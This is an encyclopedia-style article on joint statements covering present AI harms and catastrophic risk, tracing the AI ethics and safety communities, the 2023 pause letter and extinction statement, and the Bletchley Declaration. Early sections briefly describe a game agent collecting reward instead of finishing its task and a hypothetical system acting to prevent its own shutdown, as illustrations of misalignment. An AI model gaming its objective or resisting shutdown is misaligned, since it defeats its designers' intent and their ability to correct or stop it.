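# Joint Statements on Present AI Harms and Catastrophic AI Risk

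## Two communities worried about AI, and the letters of 2023

Joint statements on artificial intelligence (AI) are texts that several parties sign and that address both present harms and catastrophic risk. Present harms are the damage AI systems already do or help to do, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, misinformation, surveillance and harm to children. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large, possibly irreversible harm from advanced AI, up to human extinction. Governments, scientists and campaigners have signed such statements since 2023.

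Researchers rarely work on both present AI harms and catastrophic risk. The AI ethics community works mainly on fairness, accountability and present harms. The AI safety community works mainly on catastrophic risk, deliberate misuse, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The two groups have different histories and mostly publish in different places. In 2023, two short public texts drew news coverage to their differences.

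### Where the communities came from

The ethics community's main conference, ACM FAccT (Fairness, Accountability and Transparency), first met at New York University's law school in February 2018. It built on workshops that had run for more than four years, and its organisers expected over 450 people from computer science, statistics, law and the social sciences. One of that year's prizes went to a case study of software that helps a county in Pennsylvania screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. The study is typical of the field because it examines a system that a public body already uses and whose mistakes affect particular families. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field's ideas to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology.

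The safety community began with an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They held that a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human, might escape human control, and that work to prevent this had to start before anyone built one. In 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers turned this worry into a technical programme with the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The problems included how to keep a system from causing side effects, how to keep it from collecting its reward without doing the task, and how people can supervise work too large for them to check.

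*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes what held this group together. The community's founding ideas came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and from longtermism, which gives the interests of people in the far future great moral weight. For a while effective altruists also supplied money, through a fund that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried backed until his exchange went bankrupt in 2022. Members exchanged ideas on web forums, made forecasts and ran prize competitions, much of it outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that working outside academia freed them from its drawbacks but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths.

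### A face classifier and a racing game

The ethics community's most familiar concern is bias, a system's tendency to favor or disfavor some group of people. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs' error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. In two standard collections of test photographs, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people were lighter-skinned, so a program could score well on them and still misjudge about a third of darker-skinned women.

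*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) uses a harmless textbook example to illustrate misalignment. A program told to maximise its score in a racing game may drive in circles collecting coins that keep reappearing, and never finish the course. It follows its instructions but doesn't do what its designers wanted.

Anyone can switch off a racing game, but safety researchers worry about a much more skilled system with the same defect and access to things that matter. Such a system might work out that a shutdown would lower its score, and act to prevent one. The result would be loss of control, a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability and separate from malicious use. Nobody has to intend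 harm for it to happen, and in that one respect it resembles the case of the face classifier.

The examples differ more in what researchers accept as proof. Buolamwini and Gebru audited products already on sale to measure whom those products failed. Roytburg and Miller contrast this with the safety community's reliance on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to provoke failures that have not yet happened outside the laboratory. An audit can identify people a system has already failed, whereas a red-teamer has to argue from a staged failure to a real one, and a sceptic can always question that step. Safety researchers answer that if a harm is irreversible, there may be no victims to count until it is too late.

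The two communities' different concerns lead them to different remedies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted 3,550 papers, about half on AI ethics and half on AI safety, by the risks and remedies in their titles and abstracts. The ethics papers most often dealt with discrimination, exclusion and toxic output, and proposed fairer algorithms, legal accountability, and ways for people to contest automated decisions. The safety papers most often dealt with badly specified systems, and favoured making models robust to attack, monitoring them, and working out what happens inside them. Ethics researchers frequently involve affected people in designing a system, a practice almost completely absent from the safety papers. Safety researchers monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which the ethics papers did not cover.

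The fields also share concerns, including unreliable benchmarks, missing governance and opaque models, but they approach them with different aims. For example, ethics researchers want explanations so that someone can be held accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Roytburg and Miller describe this as a contrast between justice and control.

People disagree about what "safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note that many writers define the field as covering only or mainly catastrophic harms from future systems. A broader definition includes accidents, misuse and any other harmful consequence, so a face classifier that misclassifies a third of darker-skinned women is a safety problem too. Readers of a text that promises "safe AI" have to work out which meaning its drafters intended, and sometimes the drafters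 will have intended both.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

AI researchers had signed public statements before 2023. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports that several thousand signed the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a conference in January 2017. The one that reached a mass audience was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, formerly of Skype. The letter asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute added that it was not seeking a ban on AI research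 in general or on the use of systems already on the market.

The drafters made their case through four questions. The first, about a present harm, was "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" The next two were about automating away jobs and building nonhuman minds that might replace people. The last, about a catastrophic harm, was "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The footnotes also mix the two concerns, citing "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper presented at the ethics community's own conference, directly above Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The policy requests included watermarks to help people recognise synthetic content, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and oversight of highly capable systems.

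According to Fortune (2023), more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed. The institute's count later passed 31,000.

A signature was poor evidence of what the signer believed. Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to 143 early signatories and received 37 contributions, 21 of them through conversations. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Many were concerned about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs or people's emotional attachment to chatbots. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is tiny and includes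 only people willing to reply, so it doesn't show how common such views were among the tens of thousands who signed. It does show that some experts signed to support a common cause, though they would have written a rather different letter themselves.

Several ethics researchers declined to support the letter because they thought it focused disproportionately on speculative risks and neglected harms the industry was already causing. This objection is now known as the distraction argument.

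On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". That sentence is the whole statement, with no list of questions or policy requests. The organisers kept it short to make severe risks easier to talk about.

*AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* in The New York Times put the number of signatories at more than 350. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, headed the list, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The pause letter had called for action from these three executives' companies in particular. The May sentence called for a "global priority" without specifying who should do what, which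 surely made it easier for them to sign. Meta's leaders did not sign, as the Center pointed out.

The sentence does not mention present harms, but the introduction on the web page mentions "a broad spectrum" of urgent risks, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls it crucial to address the damage people already feel. Few readers will have seen either. The sentence circulated widely, and pollsters soon adopted it word for word. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in a July 2023 YouGov poll, compared with roughly 40% of the Harvard undergraduates who answered a survey in 2024.

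### More than two camps

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues at length against the impression, easily formed from newspapers in 2023, that everyone in the field belonged to one of two sides. It first describes the stereotypes. The "ethics" side cares about social harm, sees its roots in society and dismisses the recent excitement about AI as hype. The "alignment" side cares about extinction, sees a technical problem and thinks the excitement is justified. The paper then challenges these stereotypes. It withholds some references to protect individuals, which suggests how heated the quarrel had become.

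They acknowledge real differences, the deepest of which, in their view, concerns the likelihood of AI agents that nobody can control. People on the safety side generally think such agents will be possible if the technology keeps developing, while people on the ethics side consider the prospect negligible for the foreseeable future. Much of their other disagreement follows from that estimate, including how urgent the matter is, how to divide money, and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. The two sides also differ in values, as safety researchers tend to count up everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are worst off now.

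Yet both groups blame competition between companies, distrust those companies to police themselves, and support many of the same regulations. Neither group is uniform, and it is hard to predict from the camp people supposedly belong to whether they think companies should publish their models or that AI firms hold too much power. Others, such as open-source developers, security professionals, enthusiasts for faster progress, and much of the population outside the rich countries, fit neither label. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of the two researchers who compared the fields' papers, also signed the extinction statement.

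Surveys of experts mostly support this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found two clusters among 111 AI experts, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, but 78% of the whole group agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of risk, from a list of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8%. Concentration of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities were all within about five points of that. The five-year horizon may have reduced the votes for more distant risks, but the answers don't look like those of two opposed blocs.

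Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. They counted keywords, and by the same count 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. Researchers seem to borrow the other community's vocabulary far more readily than they write papers with its members.

### Three kinds of joint statement

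The extinction statement is not a joint statement by the definition at the start, because it names a single kind of danger. The pause letter partly qualifies because its drafters argued from both agendas, but their central demand concerned only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Fuller examples come in three main kinds. Governments issue declarations, which diplomats negotiate until every state can accept the wording; the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is the model. Scientists sign open letters, usually as individuals and usually after a small group has drafted the text. Campaign coalitions publish platforms, or lists of demands that member organisations agree to press together. An early one appeared in October 2023, when the youth group Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute proposed three American policies to address what the title called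 "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats".

Each joint statement involves the same gamble. People who would never sign each other's statements may sign a shared one, and politicians may listen to a united group when they would ignore two quarrelling factions. But a shared text may equally give each danger only a line or two and leave nobody pressing hard for either.

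## How the Bletchley Declaration put bias and loss of control in one text

The first government declaration of this kind came out of the AI Safety Summit, which British prime minister Rishi Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains the text and lists the 28 countries that agreed to it. They were Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda from Africa; Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States from the Americas; Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea from Asia and the Pacific; Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates from the Middle East; and France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom from Europe. The European Union also signed, so some commentators counted 29. New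 Zealand joined in October 2024.

The declaration does not bind its signatories, so its wording is most of what they agreed on. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who represented Sunak in the preparations, told MPs a week later that it was "the sense of the countries" and not a treaty. He added in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) that officials "had to keep the declaration relatively high-level".

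### The paragraph on present harms

The signatories begin with AI's opportunities and note that AI systems already operate in housing, employment, education, health and justice. Almost everything they say about present harms is in the third paragraph, which is 106 words long. There they acknowledge "significant risks" in those areas. They welcome international efforts in "existing fora" and the recognition that ten things need to be addressed: human rights; fairness; ethics; safety; accountability; regulation; human oversight; the reduction of bias; privacy and data protection; and transparency and explainability. They also note possible "unforeseen risks" from AI's capacity to manipulate content or generate deceptive content. They call all these issues "critically important" and affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

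That last sentence is strong, but the sentences before it are weaker. The governments welcome the recognition that bias mitigation needs to be addressed, without saying who recognizes this, and point to other forums for that work. They do not promise to reduce bias. The ten items are values and remedies, so the paragraph never describes anyone an AI system has harmed. "Unforeseen" is also a strange word for the risks of deceptive content in November 2023, eight months after the pause letter raised the question of machines flooding information channels with propaganda.

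Leaving these harms to other bodies was already British policy. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined AI safety broadly as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including physical, psychological and economic harms, but limited the summit mainly to two risks, misuse and loss of control. The government said that misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own policies. It did not want to duplicate work at bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. This is a reasonable argument for a two-day meeting of about 100 people. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that a definition of safety based on extreme risks would "place all existing AI systems out of scope" of international efforts. The signatories partly met that objection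 by including existing systems in the text.

### The paragraph on frontier AI

The signatories count the most advanced general-purpose models as frontier AI, along with some specialised systems that could cause harm. They identify two sources of risk, "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase is the declaration's only reference to misalignment. They are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that amplify risks such as disinformation. They see "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and affirm that "deepening our understanding" of these risks, and of actions to address them, is "especially urgent".

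The governments call it urgent to address present harms and "especially" urgent to understand frontier risks, though addressing a problem is a bigger undertaking than understanding it. In the frontier paragraph, they also explain where the danger comes from, why it is hard to predict (nobody fully understands what the models can do) and which fields worry them most. In the earlier paragraph, on present harms, they don't explain how bias arises or whom it hurts. Disinformation is the one harm that appears in both paragraphs, as deceptive content in the first and as something frontier models might make worse in the second.

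An earlier draft was blunter about the frontier. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, quoted for Bloomberg from a version dated 16 October. Several phrases changed before publication:

| Draft of 16 October | Published declaration |
|---|---|
| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
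| "The most significant of these risks arise from" | "Substantial risks may arise from" |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

The word "dangerous" does not appear in the published declaration, but it does appear in the UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). The most important difference between the draft and the published text is in the last row. The draft described a system that acts to gain influence at people's expense, which is the scenario safety researchers fear. The published phrase covers that scenario, but it would also cover a chatbot that misunderstands an instruction. The published text kept "catastrophic", the word Sunak's officials had most visibly pressed for.

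### One programme of work, on frontier risk

After the two risk paragraphs, the governments resolve to cooperate on "the broad range of risks posed by AI" through existing forums. For frontier risks, they resolve to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, including at future summits. They say that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encourage them to be open about their plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities. They do not similarly single out anyone responsible for older systems, such as an employer that uses software to sift job applications or a benefits office that lets a program decide claims.

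The closing agenda for "addressing frontier AI risk" has two items. The first is to identify risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them. The second is for each country to develop policies based on those risks, including more transparency from frontier developers, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and more expertise inside government. The signatories also promise to support an international research network on "frontier AI safety".

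The agenda contains nothing on auditing systems already in use or on redress for people they harm, and the signatories name no task, body or date for the ten items in the earlier paragraph. The agenda's first item does place the work within "a wider global approach to understanding the impact of AI in our societies", and tests of frontier models might well include tests for bias. The British press release covers these matters in a single sentence: "Countries also noted the risks beyond frontier AI, including bias and privacy."

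Bias was on the summit's own agenda, however. When the committee's chair asked Clifford whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk, he replied, "I think it is a safety risk." A roundtable on the risks of integrating AI into society opened with a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. When the chair asked which points had been hardest to agree on, Clifford refused to discuss the negotiations but named three open questions. One was how far bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues, on which he expected "fierce international debate". That may be why the declaration included bias in a list, which governments could all accept without agreeing on whether bias belonged under "safety".

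### Who pressed for a broader text, and when

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners wrote to Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) announced the letter for Connected by Data, a campaign group that coordinated it with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. Signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. They called the summit "a closed door event" and said it was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks of systems built by the companies that were trying to shape the rules. Their own examples were people fired by an algorithm, profiled by lenders based on identity or postcode, or subjected to biometric surveillance or discredited predictive policing. They wanted the communities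 most exposed to these harms to have an equal seat at the table, and added that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

On 1 November Kamala Harris, then vice-president of the United States, gave a speech at the American embassy in London. She began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons, which people call existential threats because they could end humanity. She then turned to threats that "to many people, also feel existential". Harris (2023), *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an older man who loses his health plan to a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. After each case she asked whether it was not existential for the person or the family. Her last example was disinformation,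 which she called existential for democracy. She proposed that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

Harris used "existential" both for threats that could end humanity and for threats that wreck one person's life. Safety researchers want the word to mark the difference between extinction, which nobody can reverse, and harms such as a wrongful conviction, which a court can overturn, at least in principle. Harris still called the threats to humanity profound and said that they demanded global action.

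The most balanced text came from Britain's four national academies, which cover medicine, the humanities and social sciences, engineering and science. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) calls it crucial to address "both the immediate impacts" of AI on lives and livelihoods and longer-term concerns about existential risk. The academies lean a little towards the near term. Long-term risks "are important", but near-term risks "must be addressed", partly because they could erode trust and slow the adoption of useful technology. The civil society groups, which argued from rights and power, would probably not have given that reason.

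No public record shows that the letter, the speech or the academies' statement changed the declaration, and the dates make it unlikely. Bloomberg's reporters saw a document in which officials aimed to settle the final wording by 25 October. If they met that target, the letter arrived five days after the wording was settled. The British government released the declaration on the morning of 1 November, according to a New York Times report archived by News Sniffer. Harris opened her speech with "good afternoon", which suggests she spoke after the release. The academies released their statement after the summit and welcomed the progress made there.

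These groups could have influenced the declaration earlier, because they all had other ways to make their views known. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, held a roundtable with civil society organisations. The British Academy hosted an official pre-summit discussion on 12 October, and the results were meant to feed into the planning, according to its *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*. The Royal Society hosted another on 25 October. American negotiators could have pressed for the broad view of safety that Harris later set out in public. A White House official's briefing (The American Presidency Project, 2023) shows that her speech was meant to urge other governments to adopt that view.

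None of this shows who wrote the paragraph on present harms, or when. The extracts from the October draft contain nothing on bias or privacy, but the reporters chose what to quote, so the passage may already have been there. It divides the work in the same way as the British introduction to the summit, so it is easy to explain without outside pressure. The Institute for the Future of Work's *AI as Co-Pilot* (2023) raises the possibility that Harris, the civil society guests or the fringe events led Sunak to talk about jobs in his closing speech, but this concerns the speech, not the declaration.

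### First reactions

The declaration's signatories drew more praise than its wording. GovInsider's *The UK’s AI Safety Summit takes cutting-edge AI as seriously* reported that John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, called China's participation the summit's "biggest achievement". Analysts interviewed by Sim for the South China Morning Post's *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* hoped that the two countries could set aside their differences on AI. A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* gave the wording "maybe B+" but thought the number and importance of the signatories very good.

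Clifford later told Schneider in an interview, *Matt Clifford*, that the organisers had always expected the "truly global" layer of agreement to be thin. He had found the Chinese side much more willing to talk than expected, and Chinese researchers were using nearly the same categories of risk as Western ones. He also believed the opportunity was brief, because China felt far behind in AI in late 2023, and he was not sure it would have agreed to even this much by the following May. Schneider suggested that Bletchley was the easy case, because governments find it much easier to call a new technology important than to limit it, and Clifford accepted that as fair.

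The words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear in the declaration, although the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, published only five months earlier, was about extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the UK Summit*, wrote that the declaration "neglected existential risk" and that the language on the most important issues had been softened. The October draft supports his claim about the softening. He still thought the summit was well worth holding. Chace, in *The Bletchley Park summit on AI safety*, also noticed that "existential" was missing, but thought the text came very close to the idea and mostly approved of the event. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start*, noted that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a separate statement calling for stricter measures against existential risk.

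People concerned with present harms also objected to omissions. Just before the summit, Chatham House's *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) complained that the published programme never mentioned gender. The declaration does not mention gender, discrimination or surveillance. On the summit's first day, civil society guests issued the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), which called for enforcement of existing laws, independent testing, and legal liability when things go wrong. Its signatories included the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Joy Buolamwini of *Gender Shades*, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. The signatories argued that without the institutions to deal with today's issues, society would be "underprepared for the problems of tomorrow".

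The Science Media Centre, a London press office, collected very different accounts of the same text in its *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*. Elena Simperl of King's College London worried about its "continued emphasis on frontier models" when older systems were "already doing real harms". Anthony Cohn of Leeds thought that it focused on distant risks from human-level AI, and that biased outputs and election deepfakes were more urgent. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College welcomed a shift away from "science fiction inspired existential risks". Nello Cristianini of Bath summarised it mainly as an agreement to develop AI in a way that protects human rights, privacy and fairness. Lewis Liu, who ran the company Eigen Technologies, accused the signatories of "doom mongering" under the influence of large technology firms, according to City A.M.'s *‘Doom mongering’ Bletchley Declaration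 slammed by tech experts for lack of scope*. People who disagreed about AI evidently read the declaration differently depending on which paragraph they took as the main one. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* also described "a very polite but fundamental disagreement" among delegates at Bletchley about what the problem was.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies long-term AI risk at Cambridge, was one of the few to comment on both paragraphs. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he was pleased that countries including Kenya, China and the United States had recognised the potential for catastrophic harm. He also warned that a focus on the frontier "must not detract" from work on the concrete harms AI was already causing, often to vulnerable people.

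Commentators with quite different worries said the declaration offered little follow-through. Meyer found few firm commitments and described its treatment of immediate harms as "broad strokes". Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, saw principles for cooperation but no roadmap. He noted that the governments merely "encourage" companies to be transparent, which made the declaration weaker than President Biden's executive order of the same week, with its binding requirements. The obvious exceptions were the new safety institutes that Britain and the United States had just announced and the promise of further summits, where governments would have to decide again how much attention to give each kind of risk.

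## The case that a shared agenda widens agreement

The idea of treating both kinds of danger together is several years older than the Bletchley Declaration and began as a way to end a quarrel among researchers. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to AI that might one day transform the world. Without taking a side, Baum argued that many people in both groups cared about what AI does to society, so they could "expend less energy debating each other" and more on projects that both approved of.

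### Four papers, 2018 to 2021

Baum thought the two sides had more in common than their arguments suggested. People who object to racial bias in criminal sentencing usually believe that every life has equal value. Many futurists start from the same principle, apply it to the far larger number of people who may live in the future, and conclude that a biased sentencing tool matters little compared with something that could end humanity.

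Baum proposed distinguishing instead between researchers who develop AI for its intellectual interest and those who develop it for society's benefit. People who want AI to benefit society, whether they worry about near-term or long-term AI, could persuade colleagues to share that goal. They could also work on technical problems that affect both weak and powerful systems, and press governments to hire people who understand the technology. Baum advised starting with near-term issues because researchers and officials already took them seriously. The habit of caring about AI's effects on society would then carry over to long-term issues, since "what is now long-term AI may one day become near-term AI".

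The paper ends with something close to a draft joint statement. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, had written in The New York Times that worry about superintelligence was a distraction from discrimination by existing systems. Baum rewrote the passage to call the field's celebration of its own cleverness the distraction. The rewrite kept Crawford's point about discrimination, added medical products, self-driving cars and military uses, and finished with "some chance" of an existential threat. The Bletchley signatories later used the same order, putting present harms before a hedged sentence on catastrophe.

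Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the perceived disconnect between the two sets of issues "a mistake" and gave each side a practical reason to read the other's work. Policies and collaborations set up now could affect the long term, so long-term researchers should want a say in them. People working on immediate problems could use the long-term researchers' forecasting and contingency planning.

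A year later, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) criticized the labels "near-term" and "long-term" in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They found that writers used them for four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. An issue can be near-term in one sense and long-term in another. For example, an unfair algorithm already in use might widen inequality irreversibly, which makes it near-term in capability and long-term in impact. The labels also led people to talk past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with survey evidence that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument never depended on its arriving soon.

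Baum wanted people to stop arguing about which impacts matter most, whereas Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted them to argue better, by stating the beliefs about ethics and the pace of AI progress behind their priorities. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, leaned towards Baum's solution. They proposed that people with near-term and long-term concerns cooperate on selected policies and leave their deeper differences unresolved, an approach based on a theory from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

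### Agreement without shared reasons

Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argued that law can work among people who disagree about basic values because they can reach incompletely theorized agreements, in which they agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species because they feel obliged to nature, because ecosystems depend on those species, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

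Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes several kinds of agreement, and the differences between them matter for joint statements. People may accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires, as when they favour racial equality but divide over affirmative action. In such cases, Sunstein notes, much of the deciding is left to people who have to apply the agreement but did not make it. People may also accept a mid-level rule, such as a ban on racial discrimination, while disagreeing about both its justification and its scope. Sunstein was most interested in agreement on particular results, such as who wins a lawsuit, among people who hold different theories or none. When an abstraction divides such people, they move to "a level of greater particularity".

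Diplomats, by contrast, tend to agree on a principle and leave others to work out how to apply it. The Bletchley signatories would probably have disagreed about what fairness requires of a benefits office, so they agreed on the word "fairness".

Liability is a better model. Sunstein points out that people support strict liability for reasons of efficiency, fair distribution or basic rights. Under strict liability, whoever causes harm must pay even if they weren't careless. In AI policy, an ethics researcher may want compensation for people harmed by a faulty system, while a safety researcher may want companies to fear the cost of a large accident. Audits can also appeal to both groups. Roytburg and Miller pair the ethics community's work on accountability with the safety community's work on "scalable oversight", because both ask how people can reliably supervise complex systems.

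Logrolling, the other way to write a shared text, doesn't require the parties to agree on the measures. Each party accepts the other's demands in return for support for its own, as when a legislator from a farming district votes for a city's railway and expects a vote for crop subsidies. Baum allowed for this too, and said that people who disagree about AI's effects can seek "quid pro quo, and compromise" as politicians do. Coalitions used both methods in their texts of 2025 and 2026.

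### Two groups and five measures

Suppose an ethics group and a safety group are drafting a joint statement and considering five measures. The invented scores below represent how much each group wants each measure. A negative score means the group would rather not have it.

| Measure | Ethics group | Safety group |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | 3 | 3 |
| Incident reporting | 2 | 3 |
| Liability for harm | 3 | 2 |
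| Bias testing | 5 | −1 |
| Training pause | −2 | 6 |

The ethics group dislikes the pause because it implies that the companies are close to building something superhuman, which the group regards as free advertising. The safety group has a milder objection to bias testing, because qualified testers are scarce and the group wants them to examine frontier models.

A text limited to shared measures contains audits, incident reporting and liability, and is worth 8 points to each group. It is easy to sign, so a national academy that would never endorse a pause might add its name, and a minister who reads the text knows that every signatory supports every line. But it leaves out bias testing and the pause, the measures the two groups wanted most. Readers also could not tell that some signatories feared extinction, or that others had met people whom a biased program had turned down for a job.

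If a parliament enacts all five measures, the longer text is worth 11 points to the ethics group and 13 to the safety group. Both do better because each gains more from its own favourite measure than it loses on the other's. The text also keeps the demands that each group's members care about enough to campaign for. However, it probably loses the support of the academy and anyone else who objects strongly to a single item. It also lets a minister adopt the cheapest measure and say that the government has responded.

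Parliaments rarely enact the whole of a petition, which changes the calculation. Suppose the short text has a 50% chance of becoming law, so it is worth an average of 4 points to each group. Adding two contentious demands, bias testing and the pause, cuts the chance for the shared measures to 40%. Bias testing also has a 40% chance of passing, but the pause has only a 5% chance. The long text is worth 5.1 points to the ethics group and 3.1 to the safety group, which helps pass a measure it did not want and gets almost nothing in return. With other numbers, the ethics group could lose instead. At Bletchley, the text included both sets of concerns, but only frontier risk got a programme of work.

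Legislators can protect themselves by putting both halves of a bargain into one bill that passes or fails as a whole, but people who sign an open letter don't control which of its demands a government acts on. A logrolled statement is therefore a much weaker bargain than a logrolled law, and the group whose demand is harder to pass carries most of the risk.

### Whether present harms lead to catastrophe

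The example assumes that each group sees the other's favourite measure as a drawback. Some writers reject that assumption because they think present harms are among the possible causes of a catastrophe. If they are right, the safety group has its own reasons to want bias testing, and the two groups don't need to trade.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives the fullest version of this argument. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a misaligned superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller disruptions that wear down institutions, markets and trust "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Climate change works in a similar way, since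 no single emission does much damage.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public argument nearly impossible. Homes are full of devices that criminals can hack, surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer believe official information riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system in the story intends this outcome or is powerful enough to cause it alone.

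This would answer people who treat the two subjects as unrelated. In a 2023 CNN interview that Kasirzadeh cites, Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, and that he did not consider hers "existentially serious". On the accumulative view, some of Gebru's concerns could become existentially serious in combination with others.

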